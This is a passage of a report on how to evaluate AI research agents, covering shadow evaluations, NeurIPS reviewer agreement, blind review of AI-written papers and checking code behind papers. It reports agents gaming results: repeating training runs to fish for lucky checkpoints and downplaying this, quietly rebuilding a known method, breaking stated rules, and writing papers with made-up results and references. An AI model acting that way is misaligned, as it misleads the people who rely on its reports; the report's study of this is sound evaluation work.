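Even so, these questions are much more open than most. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixes the research problem and has a separate agent write all the code, so the model under test only designs experiments and interprets them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts on that task. It reached the same score with less than half as much computing for its experiments, although the margin of error is wide. Choosing the problem seems to be harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading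 political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Organisers can reasonably supply a good question, but they will then have done a part of the research that is difficult for current models, and the verdict won't cover it.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

Using an unpublished paper deals with contamination neatly, and the agent can still search the whole internet as a human researcher would.

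The drawback is that outsiders can check only one of the two cases. The paper for the other was still private when Kirgis and colleagues published, so they withheld the agent's paper on that question and its detailed logs.

Each question is also usable only for a short time. Personas became public in July 2026, and any model trained on later text may have learned its findings. Testing next year's models will require questions from new unpublished papers, and those questions may be easier or harder than these two. A higher grade next year could then reflect an easier question instead of a better model. Organisers could check this by giving an old model and a new one the same question while it is still private.

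### Time, money and computing

Each agent had $3,000 in API credits, which pay for use of the model, and separate credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs) to run experiments. The deadline was originally 120 hours and was later extended to six days. Kirgis and colleagues based the computing budget on the original authors' estimates of what one question from their paper would need. Those authors had worked on their papers for months and used far more GPU time.

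The agents left most of the money unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third of its API budget (roughly $1,000), and the TabPFN agent used about 40% (roughly $1,200). Both could check their spending at any time, and the instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

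This makes it less likely that a bigger budget would have rescued the papers. It also means organisers should decide beforehand whether to treat an agent's stopping early as part of the result or tell the agent to continue. According to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped before its time was up, so its score measures the agent together with the people who kept it working.

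The length of the run can also change which system looks better. The company Bespoke Labs ran 29 machine-learning research tasks for 24 hours each and found that the ranking of models depended on when in the run they were compared. Saving the agent's work at regular intervals takes little effort and lets evaluators see how the ranking changes.

### What help to allow, and how to record it

Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times in the course of the experiment, apart from routine matters such as supplying login details.

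OpenClaw, the scaffold the researchers used, had a bug that crashed the session. Their fix restarted the agent with a short summary and a pointer to its files, so the agent lost some of what it had been keeping track of each time. It restarted 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The researchers doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers had similar faults despite this difference.

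The researchers also extended the deadline by 24 hours. The agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, and the researchers wanted to see the agents' best work. Finally, the researchers asked for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable.

Repairing the bug removed an obstacle that had nothing to do with research, but asking for a rewrite helped with the research itself, because recognizing that a paper is unreadable is part of a researcher's job. The papers received low grades for clarity even after this help. Kirgis and colleagues kept the versions from before and after the rewrite, so readers can see what the request changed, which is more useful than just a note that somebody intervened.

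### The paper, the process or the system

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 259 works on AI systems that build documents, software and other deliverables, separates evidence about the delivered artifact from evidence about the steps that led to it and about the system. Each kind of evidence needs its own preparation. Graders can judge the artifact with only the paper and a standard, but to judge the process, the organisers have to save complete logs from the start and find people to read them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their team spent over a hundred hours on this.

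Drawing conclusions about a system requires more runs, preferably with more than one scaffold. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objects that the OpenClaw scaffold, rather than the model, might have caused many of the failures they describe, such as poor budgeting and stopping too soon. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, includes a similar objection from an outside expert, who thought a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems.

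### What the original authors thought of the papers

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute drafted the review of the Personas paper, and Nguyen of the University of Toronto drafted the review of the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
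| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents had been good at the practical work. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither did. The authors found the agents' opening ideas sensible and close to their own early ones. Africa also singled out one surprising finding. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers did not.

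Kirgis and colleagues sort what went wrong into five recurring failures.

The agents showed poor judgement about what counts as publishable research most clearly in the evidence they accepted. The Personas agent chose five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of vocabulary associated with it. Africa pointed out that this is close to circular, since a model trained on that text will use those words.

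The agents were also uncreative when their plans ran into trouble. Each could request a review from a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa noted that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

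The agents also did not start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours building the case that no approach of this kind would work.

The budgets went unspent because the models were poorly aware of their resources. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how long work takes people, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

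The last failure is instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules early on and later broke them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page although the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also stopped exploring well before the 48 hours they had been told to spend on it, although a helper agent could waive that rule by declaring the exploration sufficient. Organisers can have a program enforce such rules, unless they want to test whether agents follow instructions.

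The explanation for the grades is less certain than the grades themselves. The collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a belief too early, and the logs are consistent with both.

### A second system, and newer ones

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN assignment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review of its draft.

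This agent overspent instead of underspending. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The researchers judged that the experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions and that the paper again made no new contribution. The paper did use a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between settings, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The published grades cover only the two Opus papers, so this comparison rests on the researchers' own reading.

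The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. But the researchers had spent much less time adjusting Codex, and one more run on one question is not enough to show whether OpenClaw was the cause.

All of this describes models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Huxiu reports that they are still improving the scaffold and testing.

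A related experiment from October suggests that the problem persisted through the summer. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up one of their papers, with a list of conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

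### How much two rejections can show

The argument for shadow evaluations is that they combine an open question, an answer the agent cannot look up, and graders who have thought about that exact question for months. It is hard to get all three together. Fixed tests lack the open question, and blind reviewers at a busy conference often lack the expertise. The method also resembles how a laboratory might use such agents, with a researcher handing over a project and then deciding whether the result is useful.

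Two papers are still a very small sample. An agent whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. Ten rejections in a row would be much stronger evidence, since they would make a success rate above about 26% implausible at the usual 95% level. More papers and several attempts at each question would help, but they would mainly require more of experts' time, as each grader needs days for a careful review. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with a larger sample.

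The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Removing the label would not help much, because authors who supplied the question will recognise a paper that answers it. Organisers could give the same question to a person and have the authors grade both papers without knowing which is which. This would also help show what a capable researcher new to the topic could achieve in six days, which nobody knows. The current grades compare the agents with a standard that the original authors took months to reach. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for this kind of comparison, at least two for each task.

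Graders' attachment to their own approach could also count against an agent that answered the question well in another way. Africa's review includes a side comment, marked as one he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This attachment probably did not decide these two cases, because the main objections were to weak evidence and unclear writing, and the AI reviewers, who had no paper of their own to defend, raised many of the same ones. The AI reviewers' judgement is unproven, though, because none of them was given a good paper to recognise, and one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Welleck's method is a partial remedy, because experts who write down the necessary conditions before the run can't invent new ones afterwards to suit their taste. A second expert who never worked on the question could check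 that the conditions do not assume a particular approach.

Organisers have preferences as well. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they say so in the paper. The graders were also coauthors of the paper. Kapoor and Narayanan want the core team of future evaluations to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result.

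### Assignments with a score to beat

An alternative is to leave the method open but define success by a numerical score. Grading then takes less work and doesn't depend on the graders' taste, but this limits the questions one can ask.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval bases its assignment on a single recent invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked agents for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

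Fable 5 produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. The model's technique also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the assignment allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

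GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved differently in the TabPFN assignment, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Having a score to beat may explain the difference, since lucky repeats raise a score but do little to persuade a reviewer. This is only a plausible explanation, because the scaffold and the topic also differed, but it is reason enough to check for lucky repeats whenever an assignment sets a target.

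InnovationEval also shows how quickly a question can become outdated. By the time Epoch AI had finished its report, new models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, and it searched the starting code for the name. For these models, the assignment now tested whether they could carry out a known idea. They still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

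In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) applied the same approach to more topics. They took five papers that had won distinctions at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the older methods and the scoring programs, which gave 39 smaller tasks in all. To check that the assignment was fair, they restored the missing methods and confirmed that these roughly reproduced the published scores. Since the papers were already public, they blocked 160 web addresses and hid search results from after October 2024.

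An agent using GPT-5 tried each of the five topics three times, with 12 hours and $10 per attempt. It completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average and beat the best older method in one of 15 attempts, on explaining predictions about time series. That attempt also beat the removed method by about 7% on average across two measures, scoring higher on one (0.589 against 0.463) but lower on the other (0.525 against 0.602).

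Garikaparthi and colleagues then changed the assignment to find out what was holding the agent back. Another 12 hours and $10 did not improve its best attempts, which had mostly levelled off after about nine hours. When the agent was given a description of the missing idea, it still did not beat the older methods, even where it built a working version. The difficulty was therefore at least partly in execution. In the shadow evaluations, which used a newer model and a budget 300 times as large, agents could run experiments reliably but chose them badly. Getting a good idea to work as well as its inventors did takes more than running experiments reliably, and the InnovationEval results suggest that even newer models still have trouble with it.

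The starter files supplied with an assignment can suggest an approach even when the brief leaves the choice completely open. In the ResearchGym logs, more than 20 attempts on one topic all followed the same recipe under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the older methods in the supplied code often set the direction.

### A checklist for the assignment

- Write down which part of research the verdict is about, and check that the brief does not already do that part for the agent.
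- Ask someone outside the project to look for hints in the background text and the supplied code.
- Let the agent report that it found nothing worth publishing, and say how the graders will treat such a report.
- Record when each model's training data end, when the answer became or will become public, and what the agent could reach online.
- Have the graders agree on the necessary conditions before the run starts.
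- Set separate limits for time, model use and computing. Save the work at fixed intervals, and decide in advance what happens if the agent stops early.
- Let a program enforce page limits and similar rules unless obedience is part of the test.
- List the help that people may give. Log each intervention with its time, reason and exact wording, and keep the version of the work from just before it.
- Plan several attempts per question and at least one with a different scaffold. If the budget allows, give a person the same assignment.

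## Choosing examiners and measuring their agreement

In the two main shadow evaluations, one author drafted the review of each paper. Another examiner might have given a different grade, so anyone planning such an evaluation needs to know how much the grade depends on the examiner. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent some submissions to two separate committees.

### The same papers before two committees

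NeurIPS reviewers do not know who wrote the papers they review. In the years of the experiments, at least three reviewers usually scored each paper from 1 to 10, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommended a decision.

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two groups, which judged these papers independently. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold. They duplicated one paper in ten and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who did not know about the other copy. The authors knew about both copies and had to answer the two sets of reviews separately.

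The figures below come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
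| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 estimate of that share is rough because it rests on so few papers, but the larger 2021 experiment gave almost the same result. The 2021 agreements include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%.

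Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The area chair stood by their own committee's decision in another 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. An evaluation should treat such a case differently from a difference in taste. If one examiner finds a real error in a proof, that examiner's low score should not be averaged with two high ones. The 2021 chairs admitted papers that only one committee had accepted, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". This rule excluded four papers. For two more, the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal.

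The committees disagreed most about the top papers. One picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, barely more than chance would produce. The experiment did not cover prizes, but this result is a reason for caution about Burnham's idea of having AI systems compete for best-paper awards. A prize would attract more attention than an ordinary acceptance and might be weaker evidence of quality.

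The second committee in the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the reviewing work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates the noise using the existing reviews of another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). With three simulated reviewers per paper, its method reproduces the 23.0% disagreement found in 2021.

### Review scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Seven years after the 2014 review, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of all 414 accepted papers with how often each had been cited. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the comparison.

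The correlation between an accepted paper's average score and its citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 for these. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

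Part of the contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also don't measure whether a paper is correct or whether it is used outside research. Even so, the result is a serious problem for predicting a paper's lasting value from its review scores. Blind reviewers can help remove poor AI papers, but there is little reason to trust their ranking of the good ones as a forecast of lasting value.

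Asking reviewers directly about future impact helped only a little. The 2014 form had a separate question on this, and the answers correlated with citations at 0.16. The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews, but its correlation of 0.25 still accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

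### AI papers under blind review

Despite this noise, blind review has one clear advantage for judging AI, because reviewers who don't know which papers a machine wrote cannot be harsher or kinder to them for that reason. Two AI systems became well known in 2025 for papers that passed review.

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results, which received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as agreed beforehand.

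People chose which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit, but they did not edit the text, code or results. The system proposed about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the researchers changed its instructions to get more practical ones. The researchers picked three ideas, had the system carry out each several times, and submitted the best paper on each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out.

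The successful paper reported that a certain training technique did not help neural networks combine what they had learned in new ways. The team inspected the paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. One of the paper's claims also contradicted its own figure. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions these problems. One of those reviewers recommended acceptance but gave a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

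Workshops like this one typically accept 60 to 80% of submissions, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for a leading conference's main programme. Huxiu notes that *Nature* published results from the project in March 2026. That publication gave the project far more prestige, but the workshop had still accepted one of its three submissions.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when its paper was accepted for the main programme of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main programme, or about one in five. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* reports that the paper, on weaknesses in the safety training of language models, had a final score in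 the top 8.2% of submissions.

People gave Zochi the general topic, made the figures, fixed the citations and small errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. Intology called Zochi "the first PhD-level agent". A published paper supports that label better than a GPQA score does. But a doctoral candidate has to answer the examiners' questions, and people wrote Zochi's replies to the reviewers.

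Neither case shows that blind reviewers would reliably catch bad AI work. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 papers with invented references at ACL conferences. Half were from a single 2025 conference, which had accepted more than 100 of them. Anyone can detect an invented reference by looking it up, so reviewers who miss these will probably miss subtler errors too. Reviewers also have a lot to read. NeurIPS reported 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions to its 2025 conference, and each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer had to take several papers.

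### The missing denominator

An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers a system wrote to get it. Suppose each of its papers has a 10% chance, and the developer submits 20. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12,$$

so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 88%. The developer should expect about two acceptances and 18 rejections, and can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rest. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this is easy to do because generating a paper costs so little.

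The same arithmetic applies to unsubmitted drafts. If a system writes a publishable paper one time in ten, and its developers read 20 drafts and can recognise a good one, they have an 88% chance of finding something to submit. Their public record could then show one submission and one acceptance, even though the system fails nine times out of ten. Intology submitted only one Zochi paper, because it considered that one valuable enough, and its announcement does not give the number of papers Zochi had written.

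Yamada and colleagues say openly that they wanted to know whether their system could produce at least one paper that passed, and that they left the success rate for later work. Even if we ignore the earlier selection, one success in three attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 90% for the true success rate.

Developers can avoid choosing which papers to submit by fixing the number of runs in advance, letting the system finish them all, and drawing a few papers at random for review. This is better than submitting every draft, which would overload the reviewers. The report should then give the number of ideas, finished drafts and submissions, including resubmissions. Resubmissions matter because, going by the 2021 experiment, a rejected paper has about a 15% chance of acceptance if it goes unchanged to a new committee.

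### Specialists who know the question

Conference reviewers may know little about a paper's exact problem and may have only a few hours to review it. A specialist can tell whether the work addresses the real difficulty, whether somebody has already tried it, and whether the evidence would persuade people in the field. The graders in the shadow evaluations had this specialist knowledge, but they were also attached to their own approach.

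People who know the work well still disagree about it. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs also surveyed authors, who know their own papers better than any reviewer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked coauthors to rank their joint papers, the coauthors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Authors also overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, with a median estimate of 70% when about 26% were accepted.

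Discussion can help. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human agreement on these pairs is about 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement across all comparisons is presumably lower, because the method drops the hardest ones.

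### One scholar's published work as the standard

An evaluation can also use a scholar's past papers as the standard and ask other people to compare the AI's research with those papers. SnyderBench, which Hall and Myers published in November 2026, uses the work of Jim Snyder, a political economist who studies American politics and was Hall's doctoral adviser.

Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then made 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. The graders, who were PhD candidates in the field and AI models, saw a model's proposal beside a condensed Snyder paper without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would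 teach them more about something important.

Graders preferred GPT-4's proposals on design only 9% of the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which does little to show whether the policy caused the difference. Nearly all the new models from January 2026 onward beat Snyder's papers on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance events separate otherwise similar groups. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews.

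The questions improved much less. DoNews reports that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons on questions, and that only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on questions than some weaker models, despite being very strong on design.

The design result may make the models look better than they are. A model writing a proposal can assume that suitable data exist and that the natural experiment will work, whereas Snyder had to make each study work with real data. Many of his papers are also decades old, and standards for this kind of evidence have risen since.

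The result on questions has a different problem. The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target, or something people value partly because a person came up with it. The second idea is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the graders could guess who had written each question. Also, if the graders had only disagreed, every model would have scored near 50%, but Hall and Myers say that graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable. The graders therefore probably shared some preference, though perhaps mostly the AI graders did.

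Hall and Myers would like to test the models against ideas that Snyder has not yet published. That would remove the advantage the models get from having seen his papers, but it would not make the graders agree.

### AI models as examiners

AI examiners are appealing because they are cheap and quick and can read everything. Evidence of how well they do the job goes back to 2024, when the first version of AI Scientist included an automated reviewer. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* reports that AI Scientist's developers tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was about 65%, compared with about 66% for human reviewers.

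The apparent tie is in reproducing a conference's decisions, which are themselves noisy. A model could do that by learning what accepted papers usually look like. The papers and decisions had also been public for some time, so the model might have seen them in training. In late 2025, the developers of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, still held that no automated method could judge the accuracy, novelty or significance of its findings.

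Newer comparisons with experts are less favourable to AI judges. On the 92 pairs of safety proposals, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. The AI marking system for student theses differed from supervisors more than twice as much as two supervisors differed from each other. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer it tested, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own.

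AI examiners might also favour AI work, since a model may give high grades to writing like its own. This bias would be a serious fault in an evaluation of AI systems because it would push every grade in the same direction. It is less of a concern for SnyderBench's design result because the human graders also preferred the newer models' designs.

AI examiners can still be useful, as their objections in the shadow evaluations showed. A person can check an objection much faster than find it, so it makes sense to have AI models list possible faults and let people decide which are real and how much they matter.

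### How many examiners are enough

If examiners disagree, the obvious remedy is to use more of them and average their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the benefit. It starts from the reliability of one examiner, $r$, which is the correlation one would expect between two examiners scoring the same set of papers separately. A reliability of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. For the average of $k$ examiners, the reliability is

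$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The reasoning is simple. Each score consists of something all examiners see in the paper plus a personal reaction to it. Averaging leaves the common part alone, while the personal reactions partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to $1/k$ of what it was. If one examiner's reliability is 0.5, the common and personal parts are equally large. Three examiners then give

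$$R_3=\frac{3\times 0.5}{1+2\times 0.5}=0.75,$$

and nine give $4.5/5=0.90$. The first two extra examiners add 0.25, and the next six together add only 0.15. If the reliability of one examiner is zero, as it may be for the human graders of SnyderBench's questions, the formula gives zero however many people one adds.

A reliability of 0.5 is a realistic starting point. Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 scores into the part that a paper's reviewers shared, each reviewer's general harshness, and their particular opinion of the paper. After correcting for harshness, they found a variance of 1.28 for the shared part and 1.27 for the particular opinions, so about half of the remaining variation was subjective.

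With three reviewers per paper, the average scores of the two committees should therefore have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. The formula gives 0.55 if a single reviewer's reliability is only about 0.29. Nine such reviewers would reach a reliability of 0.79 instead of 0.90.

The likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee shared influences that the other committee did not, such as the chance to read and discuss one another's reviews. Nearly all the 2014 papers went to only one committee, so any opinion its members shared would have looked like a quality of the paper. An organiser who measures agreement only within one panel can make the same mistake. To check for it, the organiser can send some of the work to a second panel that has no contact with the first.

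### When examiners share a bias

Even two separate panels can agree for a bad reason. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on their number of references. The committees' decisions would match perfectly but would not reflect the papers' quality.

This does not show up in the formula, which counts everything the examiners have in common as quality. Suppose half of what they have in common is a taste for confident, polished prose, unrelated to how good the research is. One examiner's reliability is still 0.5, and agreement still rises as the formula predicts when examiners are added, but the share of the variation that comes from quality rises much less.

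| Number of examiners | Agreement between two such panels | Share of variation due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With nine examiners, the two panels would agree closely, yet more than half of the variation in their scores would be unrelated to the quality of the research. Hiring more examiners from the same group would never raise the last column above 0.50.

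Nine runs of one AI model are an extreme case of examiners sharing biases, since every run has the same training and preferences. Models from different companies may be somewhat better, but they learned from much of the same text. Human specialists share biases too, such as the fashions of their field, although they are less likely to share a preference for machine-written prose.

A panel should therefore include examiners who are likely to make different mistakes. It could combine the scholar who posed the question, a specialist who has never worked on it and a researcher from a neighbouring field, with AI models suggesting faults for them to check. Each examiner should record a score before any discussion, just as British thesis examiners first write separate reports, because one persuasive person can make a whole panel agree. Cortes and Lawrence also suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance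 and originality separately and letting the committee decide how to combine the scores. Separate scores would show when examiners agree only about clarity.

Organisers can test a panel directly by mixing in papers whose quality they already know. One could be a good unpublished paper written by a person, and another could be a copy of it with an error added to the central argument. If the examiners give both the same grade, their agreement about the AI papers is very weak evidence that they graded those papers correctly.

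## Checking the work behind the text

Examiners who have only the paper cannot tell whether its experiments took place. Readers mostly trust human authors on this. Inventing a convincing study used to take a lot of work, and a researcher who was caught could lose their career. An AI system has no career to lose, and it can write up an experiment it never ran as easily as one it did. A persuasive manuscript is therefore much weaker evidence that the work was done than it used to be.

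Checking a result usually takes longer than generating it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for checks that have not yet been done when people start to rely on a result.

### What reviewers found in the files

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, published in May 2026, a team at Cornell University had three ordinary coding agents produce computer science papers in a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. The team gave each agent the name of a field, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and the agent had to find an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, so together they produced 117 papers, at about $9 each.

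The team reviewed every paper in three ways. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored each paper from the manuscript alone, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper alongside its files. They concentrated on integrity instead of novelty, because whether a reported number matches the results file is a question of fact.

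Based on the manuscripts alone, the tool gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. But its scores barely distinguished good human papers from weak ones. The averages for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

When the reviewers could open the files, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, which nearly closed the gap between them. Almost all the papers now scored below the acceptance threshold. The team concluded that none of the 117 was good enough for a leading conference.

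| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Paper does not match its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or seriously wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The fall in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second review had different reviewers and instructions as well as more files, and it did not include the human papers. A better test would give one reviewer the same paper with and without its files. The inspectors' counts are stronger evidence, although nobody did the same count for human papers.

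The two kinds of review also favored different papers. Codex and Kimi Code got higher manuscript-only scores in fields that need graphics processors, but reviewers who saw the files preferred both agents' work in the other fields. According to the team, this is because agents can write polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision, where the experiments are harder to carry out properly.

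All three models are now several months old, so newer ones may invent less. But the agents differed enough to justify checking each system separately. Kimi Code sometimes made up results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex was much more honest, but partly because it attempted so little, and it often described its work as a pilot study. An evaluation that checked only for integrity would reward agents for attempting little.

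Outsiders usually cannot inspect the work this way. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public. Of these systems, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. (A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records each step it took.) Only 38% reported any check that the work was new. Nine of the systems fed their results into the next round of research without human help. Only one of those nine had an outside check that validated results as the system worked, and it predates language-model agents.

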